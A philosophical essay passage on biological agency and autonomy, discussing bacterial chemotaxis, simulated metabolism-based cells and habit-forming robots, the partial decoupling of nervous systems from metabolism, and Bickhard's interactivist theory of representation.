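In the 1960s, Julius Adler showed that some chemicals attract *E. coli* although it can't metabolize them, while others that it metabolizes extensively do not seem to attract it. Some mutants are also no longer attracted to a chemical but can still metabolize it. Adler concluded that metabolizing an attractant is neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) explain in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* that most researchers then treated chemotaxis as metabolism-independent. On this view, metabolism builds the receptors and motors, but how well it is running has no short-term effect on where the cell swims.

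This is a difficulty for the claim that agency depends on constitutive autonomy. On that claim, swimming toward sugar can succeed or fail because it affects the cell's continued existence. But the receptor responds to whatever binds to it, whether or not it helps the cell. Swimming is also expensive. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, estimate that building the swimming apparatus takes up to several percent of the cell's protein, and that running it takes up to several percent of its energy. A cell that swims toward methylaspartate pays this cost and gets no food for it. (Whether it has also made an error about its surroundings is a separate question about representation.)

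A defender can reply that the chemicals that attract bacteria usually benefit them. Colin and colleagues report that among similar chemicals, the strongest attractants tend to be those that bacteria consume first. Bacteria that evolved to digest pollutants apparently also evolved an attraction to them. Even an attractant with little immediate food value can be useful. *Bacillus subtilis*, for example, seems to follow some chemicals because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter.

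This reply is plausible for a bacterium in the gut or the soil, where chemotaxis often helps it feed. But natural selection matched the receptors to useful chemicals, and nothing in the pathway detects whether the match still holds. This is awkward for the organizational account, which was supposed to derive norms from what a system does now, not from its ancestry. A bacterium that spent its whole life in a gradient of methylaspartate would never benefit from its chemotaxis. We could still say that it has a *capacity* to feed itself by swimming, but only by considering environments that it never enters. Defenders of the account then have to specify which environments count, and the obvious answer is those where its ancestors lived.

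The pathway also doesn't quite fit Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. *E. coli* detects a tendency in the concentration outside the cell, not in its own distance from the viability boundary. A starving cell and a well-fed one with the same receptors would respond to methylaspartate the same way, at least over a few minutes.

Over longer periods, metabolism does affect swimming. Colin and colleagues explain that *E. coli* turns up its motility genes when it is growing on a poor food source, when finding a better one would help most, and turns them down when food is rich. Not everyone would see short-term independence from metabolism as a defect, since it resembles the decoupling that Bich and colleagues require for regulation. A cell that had to digest a molecule before responding to it would generally respond later than one with a surface receptor.

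### Sensing energy instead of the chemical

*E. coli* can also respond to a chemical's effect on its metabolism. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, metabolism continually influences the signals that control swimming. The best-studied form is energy taxis, in which receptors respond to changes in the cell's energy production.

According to *Bacterial aerotaxis*, Aer is one of five receptors that control swimming in *E. coli* and is the cell's main sensor of its internal energy levels. Cells get energy from food partly by passing electrons along a chain of molecules. Aer carries a molecule that gains or loses electrons as the state of this chain changes. *Redox properties and PAS domain structure of the Escherichia coli energy sensor* describes how this changes Aer's shape, which in turn changes the activity of CheA. CheY then carries the signal to the motors, as usual. A second receptor,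 Tsr, binds serine but also detects changes in the voltage and acidity differences across the membrane, which the cell uses as a source of power.

Adler had used glycerol as an example of a food that does not attract *E. coli*. But Zhulin, Rowsell and colleagues (1997), in *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium*, found that it does attract the bacteria, at concentrations as low as one micromolar, but only if they metabolize it. When they supplied lactate as another source of energy, the same glycerol no longer increased the voltage across the membrane or made a difference to the cell's energy supply, and the attraction disappeared.

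In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, energy taxis seems to be the dominant behaviour. Egbert and colleagues list several findings that are nearly the reverse of Adler's. The bacterium is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but can't be metabolized. If researchers block the metabolism of one food, the bacterium stops approaching that food but continues to approach others. If it already has one usable food, it no longer approaches the rest.

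In *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis to antibiotic-induced ROS*, Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that the energy sensor Aer also makes *E. coli* swim away from oxidizing conditions, including those produced by certain antibiotics.

These findings weaken but don't remove the objection from useless attractants. *E. coli* has both kinds of chemotaxis, so only some of its swimming depends on its energy supply. A cell also needs more than energy. It could have plenty of energy but be short of nitrogen, and Aer would not detect that shortage directly.

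### A simulated cell without sensors

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much chemotaxis a metabolism could produce without receptors or a signalling pathway. They call this metabolism-based chemotaxis because metabolism acts directly on movement.

Their simulated cells live in a square 200 units wide. Each cell has a simple metabolism, in which a catalyst turns an energy resource and a material resource into more catalyst and waste. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so without enough resources it gradually disappears. At each step, the cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles, and the probability of a tumble is proportional to the amount of catalyst.

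This produces a different strategy from gradient climbing, which Egbert and colleagues call selective stopping. Where resources are scarce, the catalyst declines and the cell mostly runs, changing direction now and then. If the cell happens to reach a rich area, the catalyst builds up until the cell tumbles so often that it hardly moves. No cell detects which direction the food is in, but when Egbert and colleagues started 100 cells on an even grid, the cells ended up gathered around the resources.

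They then changed what was available:

| Change to the environment | What the cells did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A second pair of usable resources everywhere | Mostly stopped gathering at the first pair | They could make enough catalyst to tumble in place wherever they were |
| A chemical that blocks the use of one resource | Left that resource but stayed at another | The blocked resource no longer supported the catalyst |
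| A poison concentrated in one area | Moved away from it | The poison slowed production of the catalyst, so they tumbled less and ran more |
| A resource that is usable only after picking up another compound | Gathered at the resource only if they had already visited the compound | The compound made the resource usable |

The first two results match findings in *Azospirillum*. The other two matter more for the theory of agency, because the cells had no receptor for the poison or the new nutrient and had not evolved to respond to either. The poison repelled them because of its effect on their metabolism, and the nutrient attracted them only once they could use it.

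Egbert and colleagues give a further example in which two chemicals are each poisonous alone but nutritious together. A metabolism-based cell would move away from either chemical on its own and stay where the two were mixed. A cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do the same. In a test with two resources and a poison, the metabolism-based cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

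This shows how a link to metabolism can help a system cope with something new. The cell doesn't need a separate rule for each chemical, because anything that changes the amount of catalyst changes how the cell moves. But this also limits what the cell can respond to. A poison that damaged the membrane without affecting the catalyst would not repel it, and a slow poison might affect the catalyst too late for the cell to escape. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) later found that behaviour based only on metabolism and behaviour based only on the environment each fail to prolong survival in some situations. A simple switch between the two could combine them effectively.

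The model is less informative about whether agency requires self-production. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the catalyst does not have to make more of itself for the cells to find food. A simpler reaction that turned a resource into something that caused tumbling would have produced much of the same behaviour. Swimming also takes no energy in the model. A cell that has almost run out of catalyst keeps swimming, and even makes longer runs, because its ability to move doesn't depend on its metabolism. Egbert and colleagues say later versions should include the energy used in movement.

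Real bacteria may have a similar direct link. Fumarate, a molecule that *E. coli* makes as it extracts energy from food, acts on the motor and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggested that this effect might produce metabolism-based chemotaxis, but noted that nobody had tested the idea.

### A robot that follows the same rule

Suppose an engineer builds a tiny swimming robot with a salt sensor. Its program compares each reading with the average of the last few seconds to tell whether the salt concentration is rising. The robot runs for 1.5 seconds if it is and 1 second otherwise, then turns at random for 0.1 seconds. At the same speed as the cell in the earlier example, it would drift toward the salt at the same 3.7 micrometres a second. Someone who saw only their tracks could not tell the robot from the bacterium. The robot gets nothing from the salt, just as *E. coli*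 gets nothing from the methylaspartate it swims toward.

If the bacterium is an agent and the robot isn't, the difference can't be in this behaviour. Perhaps the difference is that the bacterium's behaviour changes with its metabolism. Giving *E. coli* lactate stops it from approaching glycerol, whereas the robot has no metabolism that could affect its search for salt.

But the engineer could replace the salt sensor with a solar panel and make the robot turn more often when its battery is charging quickly. The robot would then behave much like the simulated cells. It would stay under a lamp, but would no longer favour that spot if the engineer lit the whole tank. If a chemical in the water clouded the panel, the robot would tend to leave the area, even though nobody had designed it to detect that chemical. Its behaviour would depend on its own energy supply, but it still wouldn't make any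 of its parts.

| System | What affects its turning | Does it make its own parts? |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* approaching methylaspartate | Change in the concentration outside | Yes |
| *E. coli* approaching glycerol | Change in its energy production | Yes |
| Simulated cell | Amount of catalyst inside | Only the catalyst |
| Robot with a salt sensor | Change in the concentration outside | No |
| Robot with a solar panel | Rate at which its battery charges | No |

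A system can therefore respond to its own energy supply without making its parts, or make its parts without responding to its energy supply in a given case.

The remaining difference is what the behaviour is for. *E. coli* uses some of its food to make new receptors, CheA and flagella, whereas the robot uses its charge only to move and run its program. Moreno and Mossio's account of agency depends on this kind of difference.

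Biologists can observe this difference, but it concerns what later happens to the food or the charge, not how either system controls its next turn. Anyone who says that only the bacterium acts has to accept that one system could act and another not, even if both controlled their movements in the same way and with the same sensitivity to their energy supply.

This isn't absurd, because the same movement can be part of different actions. Two people can write the same name, one to sign a contract and the other to practise a signature, but both are doing something. Showing that the robot is doing nothing would require a further premise, that norms must come from self-production, which doesn't follow from chemotaxis alone. A mutant *E. coli* that can't swim also rebuilds itself if kept in a flask of nutrients.

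### Fulda on flexible goal pursuit

Fulda instead defines agency as a capacity of the whole organism to respond to affordances, which are what its surroundings offer for or against its goals. This capacity comes in degrees, and bacteria have a simple form of it. If agency required cognition, bacteria would have to be either mere automata or fully cognitive, and Fulda finds neither believable. They adapt too well to be automata, but they can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that people do.

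On this view, we should look at whether an organism keeps pursuing a goal as circumstances change, without first having to show that each response helps it survive. *E. coli* does fairly well by this standard. It can climb a chemical gradient from different starting points and over a huge range of concentrations. If it gets stuck circling near a surface, a tumble can free it to continue up the gradient.

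It is less clear what goal the bacterium is pursuing. In a gradient of methylaspartate, its behaviour suggests that its goal is methylaspartate, not food. This behaviour doesn't show whether food is the real goal and methylaspartate merely misleads it. In the glycerol experiment, *E. coli* approaches glycerol when this increases its energy production and stops when lactate makes glycerol unnecessary, so energy looks like a better description of the goal than glycerol does. Flexible pursuit is therefore the best guide to a bacterium's goal when its behaviour depends on its metabolism.

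Flexibility also doesn't clearly separate bacteria from machines. Suppose a mutation reversed the motor's response to CheY, so that the cell ran for 1 second up the gradient and 1.5 seconds down it. It would drift away from food at 3.7 micrometres a second. Methylation would keep resetting CheA's activity, but nothing in the pathway would correct the direction, though the cell's descendants might evolve a correction. Di Paolo's simulated robots recovered from a similar reversal of their vision, so in this respect they were more flexible than the bacterium. Fulda could call the robots' goal derivative, like the guided missile's, but then the robots would differ from bacteria in the origin of their goal, not in flexibility.

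## How nervous systems became partly independent of metabolism

An *E. coli* cell is so small that CheY can reach the motors by drifting through the cell. This would be too slow in a larger body, because drifting time grows roughly with the square of the distance. If a molecule drifts 2 micrometres in a tenth of a second, it takes about 28 hours to drift 2 millimetres, so a small worm that relied on drifting molecules to carry signals from its skin to its muscles would take more than a day to react to an attacker.

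Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, argue that nervous systems solved this problem by becoming partly independent of metabolism. This independence matters for the theory of agency because the dependence argument ties an organism's norms to its continued existence. If an animal's behaviour is somewhat independent of the chemistry that keeps it alive, the animal may also have standards of success that have little to do with staying alive.

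### Why chemistry limits movement

Barandiaran and Moreno describe other difficulties besides distance. Signalling molecules share the cell's interior with the reactions that build the cell. A few extra signalling pathways do little harm, but the more there are, the harder it is to keep them from disturbing metabolism. A large body also has to move as a unit, so signals must reach many parts at nearly the same time.

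*Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. It has no neurons, so it coordinates the hairs with an electrical change that spreads across its surface as calcium passes through channels in the membrane. This is much faster than diffusion, but the change spreads evenly, which limits the cell's ability to send different signals to different parts of its body.

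Some plants also use electrical signals, and a Venus flytrap can close on an insect in a fraction of a second. Barandiaran and Moreno accept that plants can respond quickly to touch, but argue that plant signals lack the selective routing of nervous systems and that plants have no muscles or skeleton to turn such signals into varied movement. So besides carrying signals quickly, neurons connect to particular cells through their branches, and these connections can grow stronger or weaker. Animals have had networks of neurons for about 600 million years.

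### What decoupling means

Moreno and several co-authors call the result "hierarchical decoupling." Decoupling here is the partial independence of one subsystem's dynamics from those of the system that builds and feeds it. It is hierarchical because metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy. Barandiaran and Moreno then define the decoupling itself by two conditions:

1. Within each neuron, the movement of ions that carries signals interferes as little as possible with the reactions that keep the cell alive.
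2. In the body as a whole, processes like digestion and circulation do not settle what the nervous system does. Its activity depends on its own internal dynamics and on what the animal senses as it moves.

One way to test whether a nervous system is partly independent of metabolism is to try to predict what it will do next. Knowing what its neurons are doing and what the animal is sensing helps more than knowing the state of its metabolism. When a frog strikes at a fly, for example, its blood sugar is about the same as it was a second earlier, but the activity of cells in its eyes has changed a great deal.

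The result of this test depends on the time scale, which Barandiaran and Moreno do not specify. Blood sugar is of little use for predicting what the frog will do in the next tenth of a second, but it may be more useful than the current activity of the frog's eyes for predicting whether it will hunt this evening. Montévil and Mossio included a time scale in their definition of a constraint for a similar reason, and the definition of decoupling seems to need one too.

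Bich and colleagues also used the word "decoupling" for the *lac* repressor. But the repressor responds mostly to sugar, whereas neurons also respond to one another, so a nervous system can produce new activity without new input. In some small circuits, called central pattern generators, interactions among neurons are enough to produce a steady rhythm.

Neurons signal to muscles with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that either occur fully or not at all. The muscle's own metabolism supplies the energy to move the limb, while the pattern of spikes determines when and how the muscle contracts. Barandiaran and Moreno compare this to two computers joined by a wire, where the sequence of changes in the signal matters rather than the electrical energy it delivers. They call the nervous system informational for this reason, but only in the engineer's sense of carrying variation from one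 place to another, which leaves open whether spikes also represent anything.

### What still ties the brain to the body

Decoupling is only partial. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, sets out the relation between metabolism and the nervous system in four parts:

- Metabolism constructs the nervous system.
- Metabolism does not fully determine the nervous system's activity.
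- Metabolism depends on the nervous system, which controls the behaviour that brings in food.
- Metabolism regulates the nervous system in turn, according to the matter and energy that this behaviour brings in.

The regulation works through bodily signals such as hunger, pain and pleasure. Barandiaran and Moreno describe these as strong disturbances that alter activity across much of the nervous system, often through chemicals such as dopamine. Hunger makes some kinds of behaviour more likely to start and others more likely to stop, without determining which muscle an animal contracts.

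In this way the body evaluates behaviour by its results, though imperfectly. Artificial sweeteners taste good without supplying much energy, as methylaspartate attracts *E. coli* without feeding it. Hunger can also come at the wrong time, like the trigger in the creature with the energy store.

Inherited wiring also constrains what an animal does. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections, arranged almost identically in every individual. But Barandiaran and Moreno think that in most nervous systems, wiring and bodily signals leave far too many possibilities open to explain the animal's orderly behaviour. They conclude that much of this order must develop through the nervous system's own activity, as the animal moves, senses the results and moves again.

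Even so, the standard of success in their 2008 paper remains biological. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal within its viability boundary, which is set by metabolism. They note that this boundary is external to the sensorimotor dynamics. A nervous system considered alone therefore looks rather like a robot that follows someone else's norms, except that these norms come from the rest of the same animal.

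### Norms that do not come from metabolism

In an earlier paper, *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno went further and argued that "the mind has a life of its own." A person who loses a chess game or forgets a friend's name has failed at something, but is as healthy as before. Barandiaran and Moreno suggest that the opposite of cognitive success is something like coma, madness or a loss of coherence in behaviour, rather than death.

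They therefore look for a second kind of self-maintenance, sensorimotor autonomy, in which patterns of behaviour support one another's stability over an individual's history. It needs a living body, at least in every case we know, but it maintains a way of behaving rather than the body itself.

Habits are the main candidates for behavior that is partly independent of metabolism. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes a habit as something that "calls" for its own exercise and becomes more durable each time a person exercises it. A person may prefer one of two equally effective ways of doing something because it is habitual and comfortable. Someone who always ties the left shoe first will probably feel that starting with the right is slightly wrong, although the order doesn't affect the shoes or the person's survival.

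If habits fade without practice, they are also precarious. Sensorimotor autonomy could then supply norms the way metabolism was supposed to, since some actions would help sustain a habit and others would weaken it.

### A simulated robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a computer model of this idea. They compare it to a trail in a field. People prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. The model works directly with the robot's sensorimotor state rather than simulating neurons. This state is the list of all the robot's current sensor readings and motor settings, each scaled from 0 to 1.

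As the robot moves, the program stores records called nodes. Each node contains a sensorimotor state, the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and a weight. When the robot later comes close to a stored state, the node influences the motors to change as they did before and to bring the robot back toward that state. Nodes with higher weights have more influence.

The weight w of a node changes according to

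dw/dt = −1 + 10d, where d = 2/(1 + exp(1000r²)),

and r is the distance between the robot's current state and the node's. When the robot is exactly at the node, d is 1 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. When the robot is far away, d is almost 0 and the weight falls by 1. The two effects balance at a distance of about 0.054, so only a close return strengthens a node.

A node's influence is proportional to 2/(1 + exp(−0.0025w)), where w is its weight. A new node has a weight of 0, which makes this factor 1. If the robot stays away from the node for 1,000 units of time, the factor falls to about 0.15, and any fresher nodes nearby will largely override the old one.

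These rules also allow a habit to outlast its nodes, as a cell outlasts the proteins it replaces. On a long loop, the robot may spend too little time near any one node to maintain that node's weight. But the program adds new nodes wherever the existing ones are too sparse or too weak, and if the robot is still following the loop, the new nodes record it.

Egbert and Barandiaran started with a robot that could move only back and forth along a line with a light on it. For 20 units of time, a separate program drove the robot back and forth on one side of the light. The nodes then took control, and the robot kept moving at nearly the same rhythm and distance from the light. When Egbert and Barandiaran returned the robot to its starting point, it soon resumed the same movement.

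They next gave a robot two wheels and two light sensors and let it roam in a flat arena. After 100 units of training, robots that had practised approaching the light kept approaching it, and robots that had practised avoiding it kept avoiding it. One group that had learned to wiggle on the way to the light kept wiggling. These behaviours lasted longer than the original nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement.

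In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They filled its memory with 5,000 nodes made by random walks, put it in random places, and watched where it went. It settled into repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five types. In one, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light. In all five, the robot stayed within a certain range of distances from the light, but robots with other random nodes formed habits of staying away from it.

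Some habits ended by themselves. One robot circled in a tight loop that moved slightly closer to the light each time. Eventually its sensor readings fell outside the range in which the habit had formed, other nodes took over, and the robot began doing something else. Egbert and Barandiaran also infer from the rules that a habit would disappear if the robot could not carry it out, since its nodes would fade without reinforcement. They therefore hold that a habit includes the movement and the features of the environment that make the movement repeatable, as well as the stored nodes.

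A robot's environment and senses help determine which habits it can form. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compared a robot that could see with one that could hear, and found that habits formed with the same sense resembled each other more than habits formed with different senses.

The model is deliberately simple. The random nodes stand in for the reflexes and parental help that get real habits started. The robot cannot learn to switch from one movement to another after ten seconds, because its sensorimotor state contains no information about elapsed time. A robot with more sensors and motors will return to exactly the same state less often, which may make it harder for habits to form.

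### Whether a habit could be an agent

Later work with the model applied the three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) to these habits. It argued that some structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them last. The candidate for agency is a structure of behaviour, and the robot's body is part of what it uses.

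The conditions fit fairly well. The nodes shape the movement and the movement renews the nodes, which gives the habit a kind of individuality. The nodes also change how the robot responds to light, so the habit modulates its coupling with the environment. The normativity condition fits because returning along the same path preserves the habit and drifting toward the light can end it.

The habit model improves on the robot with a battery because no single number in it specifies when a habit dies. Egbert and Barandiaran chose how fast nodes fade, but a habit's survival also depends on the path, the light and the robot's other habits.

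But a trail in a field fits much the same description. Walkers follow the short grass and keep it short by walking on it, yet nobody thinks that a walker who takes a different route has failed by the trail's standards. The habit also does not maintain the rules by which repetition strengthens nodes, since the computer applies them whatever the robot does. If a pattern that renews itself in a medium someone else provides is enough for agency, then trails are agents too.

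One reply is to require more than a single pattern. *Sensorimotor agency* proposes a network of precarious sensorimotor schemes that stabilize one another. Someone's habits of going to bed early, waking early and running before work might form a small network of this kind, since losing any one would make the others harder to keep up. The requirement resembles the organizational differentiation that Mossio, Saborido and Moreno used to distinguish a cell from a flame, with a single habit being more like the flame.

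Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether agency requires a self-regulating set of habits or only one. They say that habits can compete with or support each other, and that one habit can prevent another from forming. For example, a robot that always avoids the light never develops habits that need bright light. This shows that one habit can influence another, but not that the robot's habits maintain each other. The case for sensorimotor agency in the robot is therefore weaker than the case for sensorimotor autonomy in people, whose habits plainly depend on one another.

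### Hunger strikes and self-sacrifice

Animals, and people especially, do many things that don't help them survive. *Sensorimotor agency* argues from this that agency cannot rest solely on biological well-being, and proposes the network of schemes as another basis. The 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues already allowed this, since it did not require the self-maintaining network to be metabolic.

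Other defenders of biological autonomy are more cautious. They understand purpose as a circular relation between what a system does and its continued existence, so purposeful behaviour that does not help an agent survive is a problem for them. Reproduction raises a similar problem, because it often places a heavy burden on the parent. They see two main options, but have not settled on either. They could say that purposes do not have to come from self-maintenance, or show that every purposeful act ultimately helps some self-maintaining system to exist.

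Suppose a prisoner refuses food until the prison allows family visits. Refusing food is a mistake by the standard of metabolism from the first day, and the prisoner feels it as hunger. But the prisoner is clearly exercising agency, and would fail by their own standard if they gave in and ate.

Sensorimotor autonomy partly explains a prisoner's hunger strike. The strike may preserve the prisoner's identity as someone who resists, along with friendships and commitments that depend on that identity. But the habit model fits a hunger strike poorly, because eating is one of the oldest habits anyone has and the strike interrupts it. Whatever the strike maintains has to be much broader than a repeated pattern of movement, and "sensorimotor" may no longer be the right word for it.

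Success is also hard to explain by self-maintenance. Two prisoners may hold out for visits with equal determination, and only one may get them. Both keep their identity as resisters, and the one who is refused may become even more committed. Success depends on whether the visits happen, and self-maintenance can at most explain why a prisoner cares about them.

A defender might say that the hunger striker is trying to secure a better life later, but can't say this of someone who knowingly dies pushing a stranger's child out of the path of a lorry. The act ends the rescuer's metabolism and habits together. When a honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, we can say that the sting helped to maintain the colony, but the rescuer and the child may have nothing in common except their society. If maintaining society counts, then almost any act maintains something.

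The defender could say instead that the rescue expresses the rescuer's identity, and that someone who hesitated might survive but never again be able to live as the same sort of person. This may well be true, but hesitating would only damage that identity, whereas the rescue ends it. If the norm came from a need to preserve the identity, hesitating would be the better choice.

A weaker claim fits both cases. Perhaps only a system that maintains itself, as a body or as a network of habits, can have purposes of its own, but those purposes need not serve its maintenance. Self-maintenance would then explain why the system has purposes at all, but not what each purpose is. The rescuer may have come to care about children through years of looking after them, and that concern can lead to an act that ends the rescuer's life.

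This position seems the most believable, but it creates a problem for the dependence argument, which explained norms by the effect of failure on a system's continued existence. If some norms don't work this way, that explanation no longer shows why a system needs to maintain itself to have norms at all, and defenders have to find another one.

### Software and hardware

Software is also partly independent of the physical system that runs it, and Barandiaran and Moreno themselves use computers to explain how nerve signals work. If decoupling allows brains to have purposes beyond metabolism, one might expect the same of programs. The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others:

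| Feature | Brain and body | Software and hardware | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Metabolism powers the neurons | The computer's power supply runs the program | Yes |
| Short-term prediction | Neural activity and sensation are better guides than metabolism | The program's state and input are better guides than voltage or temperature | Yes |
| Effects on movement | Spikes control a muscle that has its own energy | Commands control a motor that has its own power | Yes |
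| Construction | The body grows the brain | People and other machines make the computer and the software | No |
| Signals of need | Hunger and pain alter activity across the nervous system | A low battery changes a program's choices only if someone has arranged for it to do so | Partly |
| Separability | Activity depends on particular cells and connections | The same program can run on another computer | No |
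| Upkeep | The brain helps to maintain the body that sustains it | Most programs do nothing to maintain the computer | Rarely |

Software is decoupled from hardware at least as clearly as a brain is from metabolism when judged by the practical test of prediction, because engineers design computers so that small changes in voltage or temperature don't alter a program's results. But that test covers only part of the definition, which also requires the underlying system to build the decoupled one. Software doesn't meet this requirement, because a computer does not grow its own software as a body grows a brain.

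A program's independence from its hardware makes it less like a nervous system, because sensorimotor autonomy was supposed to depend on patterns that disappear when nothing keeps them going. If a server burns down, a copy of the program can carry on elsewhere, whereas a brain's activity ends with the brain. Even the habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's model are less precarious than they look. An experimenter could save the nodes, let a habit die out, and load them again a year later, but nobody can restore a person's lost habit this way.

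The most important difference is in upkeep. A brain controls breathing, adjusts the heartbeat and directs the search for food. The oxygen and food keep the whole body alive, including the brain's own neurons. If the brain stopped controlling breathing, it would begin to die within minutes.

Some software protects the hardware it runs on. A program that controls a computer's fans keeps the processor from overheating, and if the processor shut down, the program would stop too. The two depend on each other, but only in a limited way, because the program had no part in making the processor, which would last for years on a shelf with no program running. A brain's activity, by contrast, brings in the material from which the body makes new proteins for its neurons. For software to do the same, it would have to obtain the power and materials to keep rebuilding its computers, and those computers would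 have to need the rebuilding to last.

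## Recursive self-maintenance and the origin of representation

*E. coli* swims toward methylaspartate, which it can't digest. This does the cell no good, but that alone doesn't mean the cell is mistaken about its surroundings. To be mistaken about them, it must represent them. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, argues that even bacteria represent their surroundings. His theory, interactivism, derives representation from self-maintenance. If he is right, being correct or mistaken about the world depends on self-maintenance, just as having norms is supposed to.

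### Switching between ways of persisting

*The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) begins with things that last only while something keeps them far from equilibrium. Pumps can keep a vat of chemicals in this state, but the chemicals then contribute nothing to their own persistence. A candle flame does contribute to its own persistence, so Bickhard calls it self-maintenant, but it has no other activity to switch to when the wax runs out.

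A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumbles when it falls. Continuing to swim helps the bacterium persist when the concentration is rising but not when it is falling. By changing what it does as conditions change, the bacterium maintains its own capacity for self-maintenance, which Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance.

According to Bickhard in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, a recursively self-maintenant system must be able to tell conditions apart, have at least two activities that help it in different conditions, and connect each condition to the right activity. The structures that do this must also change much more slowly than the activities they control, as a cell's receptors outlast its runs and tumbles. Bickhard identifies metabolism with the upkeep of these slower structures. He also imagines a cell that only "burns" sulphur. Its metabolism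 might be complicated, but the cell would not be recursively self-maintenant because it does not switch between activities.

Recursive self-maintenance resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity, but Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, objects that Di Paolo attached adaptivity to a theory of self-production that had no room for change. Bickhard starts from a system's relation to the thermodynamic conditions it needs, and says that self-maintenance has no direct connection with producing components. On this account, a flame has a low grade of autonomy even though it makes neither its wick nor its wax. Moreno and Mossio set a higher standard for autonomy because they require closure of constraints.

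### What an activity presupposes

On Bickhard's account, something serves a function for a system when it helps the system persist. A parasite's heart serves a function for the parasite but not for the host. An activity usually succeeds only under certain conditions, which Bickhard calls its dynamic presuppositions. A heart's pumping helps only if the vessels contain blood, and swimming up a gradient helps only if it leads to something useful.

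His route from there to representation has four steps:

1. A recursively self-maintenant system starts an activity in response to some difference it detects.
2. The activity will help the system only if the environment meets certain conditions.
3. Starting the activity therefore treats the environment as one that meets them.
4. The environment may not meet them, in which case the system has treated it incorrectly.

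Bickhard regards truth and falsity as the basic marks of representation, so he takes this possibility of error to be its simplest form. The content of the representation is the set of presupposed conditions. The system doesn't need to store a description of them, just as a person can sit down without thinking about whether the chair will hold.

More complex animals have to choose among several activities. A frog might have a fly on each side and a worm in front, and to select one it needs some internal indication of what it could do next. Activity in its visual system can set up an indication that flicking its tongue in a certain direction would lead to eating. Bickhard calls the visual response "contact," because it distinguishes one kind of situation from another without characterizing either. The content comes from the indication, which can be false. Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation,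 Representation* concludes that the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly.

### The argument against codes

Bickhard rejects the view, which many theories would take, that the frog's visual activity represents a fly because it is correlated with flies, much as a code is correlated with a message. He argues that codes only borrow their content. In Morse code, three dots stand for S, but only for people who already know the letters, the dots and how they correspond. He thinks the same is true of natural correlations. Physicists can learn about fusion in the sun by counting neutrinos in a mine because they already know how the two are related. If everything in a brain were a code, something in the brain would have to know what each code stood for, and that knowledge would need another code, and so on without end.

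Bickhard claims that codes can't be the most basic kind of representation. The neuroscientist Brette stresses in *What is computational neuroscience?* that this still allows codes to represent things, as Morse code represents letters.

He adds two other objections. One is that brain activity correlates with too many things. When someone looks at a table, their brain activity is correlated with the table, but also with the light reaching their eyes, the activity of their retinas, and the table as it was yesterday. The theory has to explain which of these the brain represents. The other is that a correlation either holds or doesn't, whereas a representation can be true, false or absent.

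The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a representation can be false. Suppose someone sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow." Fodor argued that this mistaken use depends on the correct one, because horses would not produce the thought unless cows did, while cows could produce it even if horses never did. Bickhard points out that a poison can bind to a neuron because it resembles a neurotransmitter, a molecule that carries signals between neurons. The poison's effect depends on the neurotransmitter's in the same one-sided way, but he does not think the neuron has misrepresented anything.

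I think the regress is the weakest of these arguments. A defender of correlations can say that nothing in the brain needs to read the code, just as nothing in a lock needs to understand a key. Causal facts could determine what a brain state represents whether or not the animal knows them. Bickhard would answer that such content exists for a scientist studying the animal but makes no difference to the animal. His case therefore depends largely on another requirement, that the system can detect at least some of its own errors.

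### Errors that the system can detect

According to an old sceptical argument, we can never check our representations, because we would have to step outside ourselves and compare them with the world. Bickhard takes this argument seriously because animals do correct their behaviour and learn from mistakes, and a theory that makes this impossible must be wrong.

His solution is that an animal compares how it anticipated an interaction would go with how it went, both of which are available inside the animal. If a frog flicks its tongue at a bead, it gets none of the usual results of eating, so it can detect that its anticipation was false without finding out that the object was a bead.

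Accounts based on evolutionary history explain error differently. On Ruth Millikan's account, roughly, a state of the frog represents flies because the frog's ancestors survived by using such states to catch flies. When the bead triggers that state, the state is false whether or not the frog notices. Bickhard objects that the frog has no access to its evolutionary history, so it can't use that history to discover what its states are supposed to represent or whether they are wrong.

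Bickhard also uses a thought experiment that Millikan discussed, in which a lion suddenly comes into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in a zoo. The two lions would behave alike, but on Millikan's account the new lion's heart would have no function and its brain would represent nothing. He concludes that functions defined by history have no effect on what an organism does.

This conclusion is less damaging than Bickhard suggests. A perfect counterfeit banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and that difference still matters. An evolutionary account also allows animals to detect errors, since a frog can notice that it missed a meal without knowing what its ancestors ate. Bickhard's account has the advantage of connecting what an animal represents with what it can check, but the connection is looser than it first appears.

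### A bacterium swimming toward saccharin

Suppose a bacterium's sugar receptor also binds saccharin, which the bacterium can't digest. It keeps swimming as the saccharin concentration rises, just as it would with sugar.

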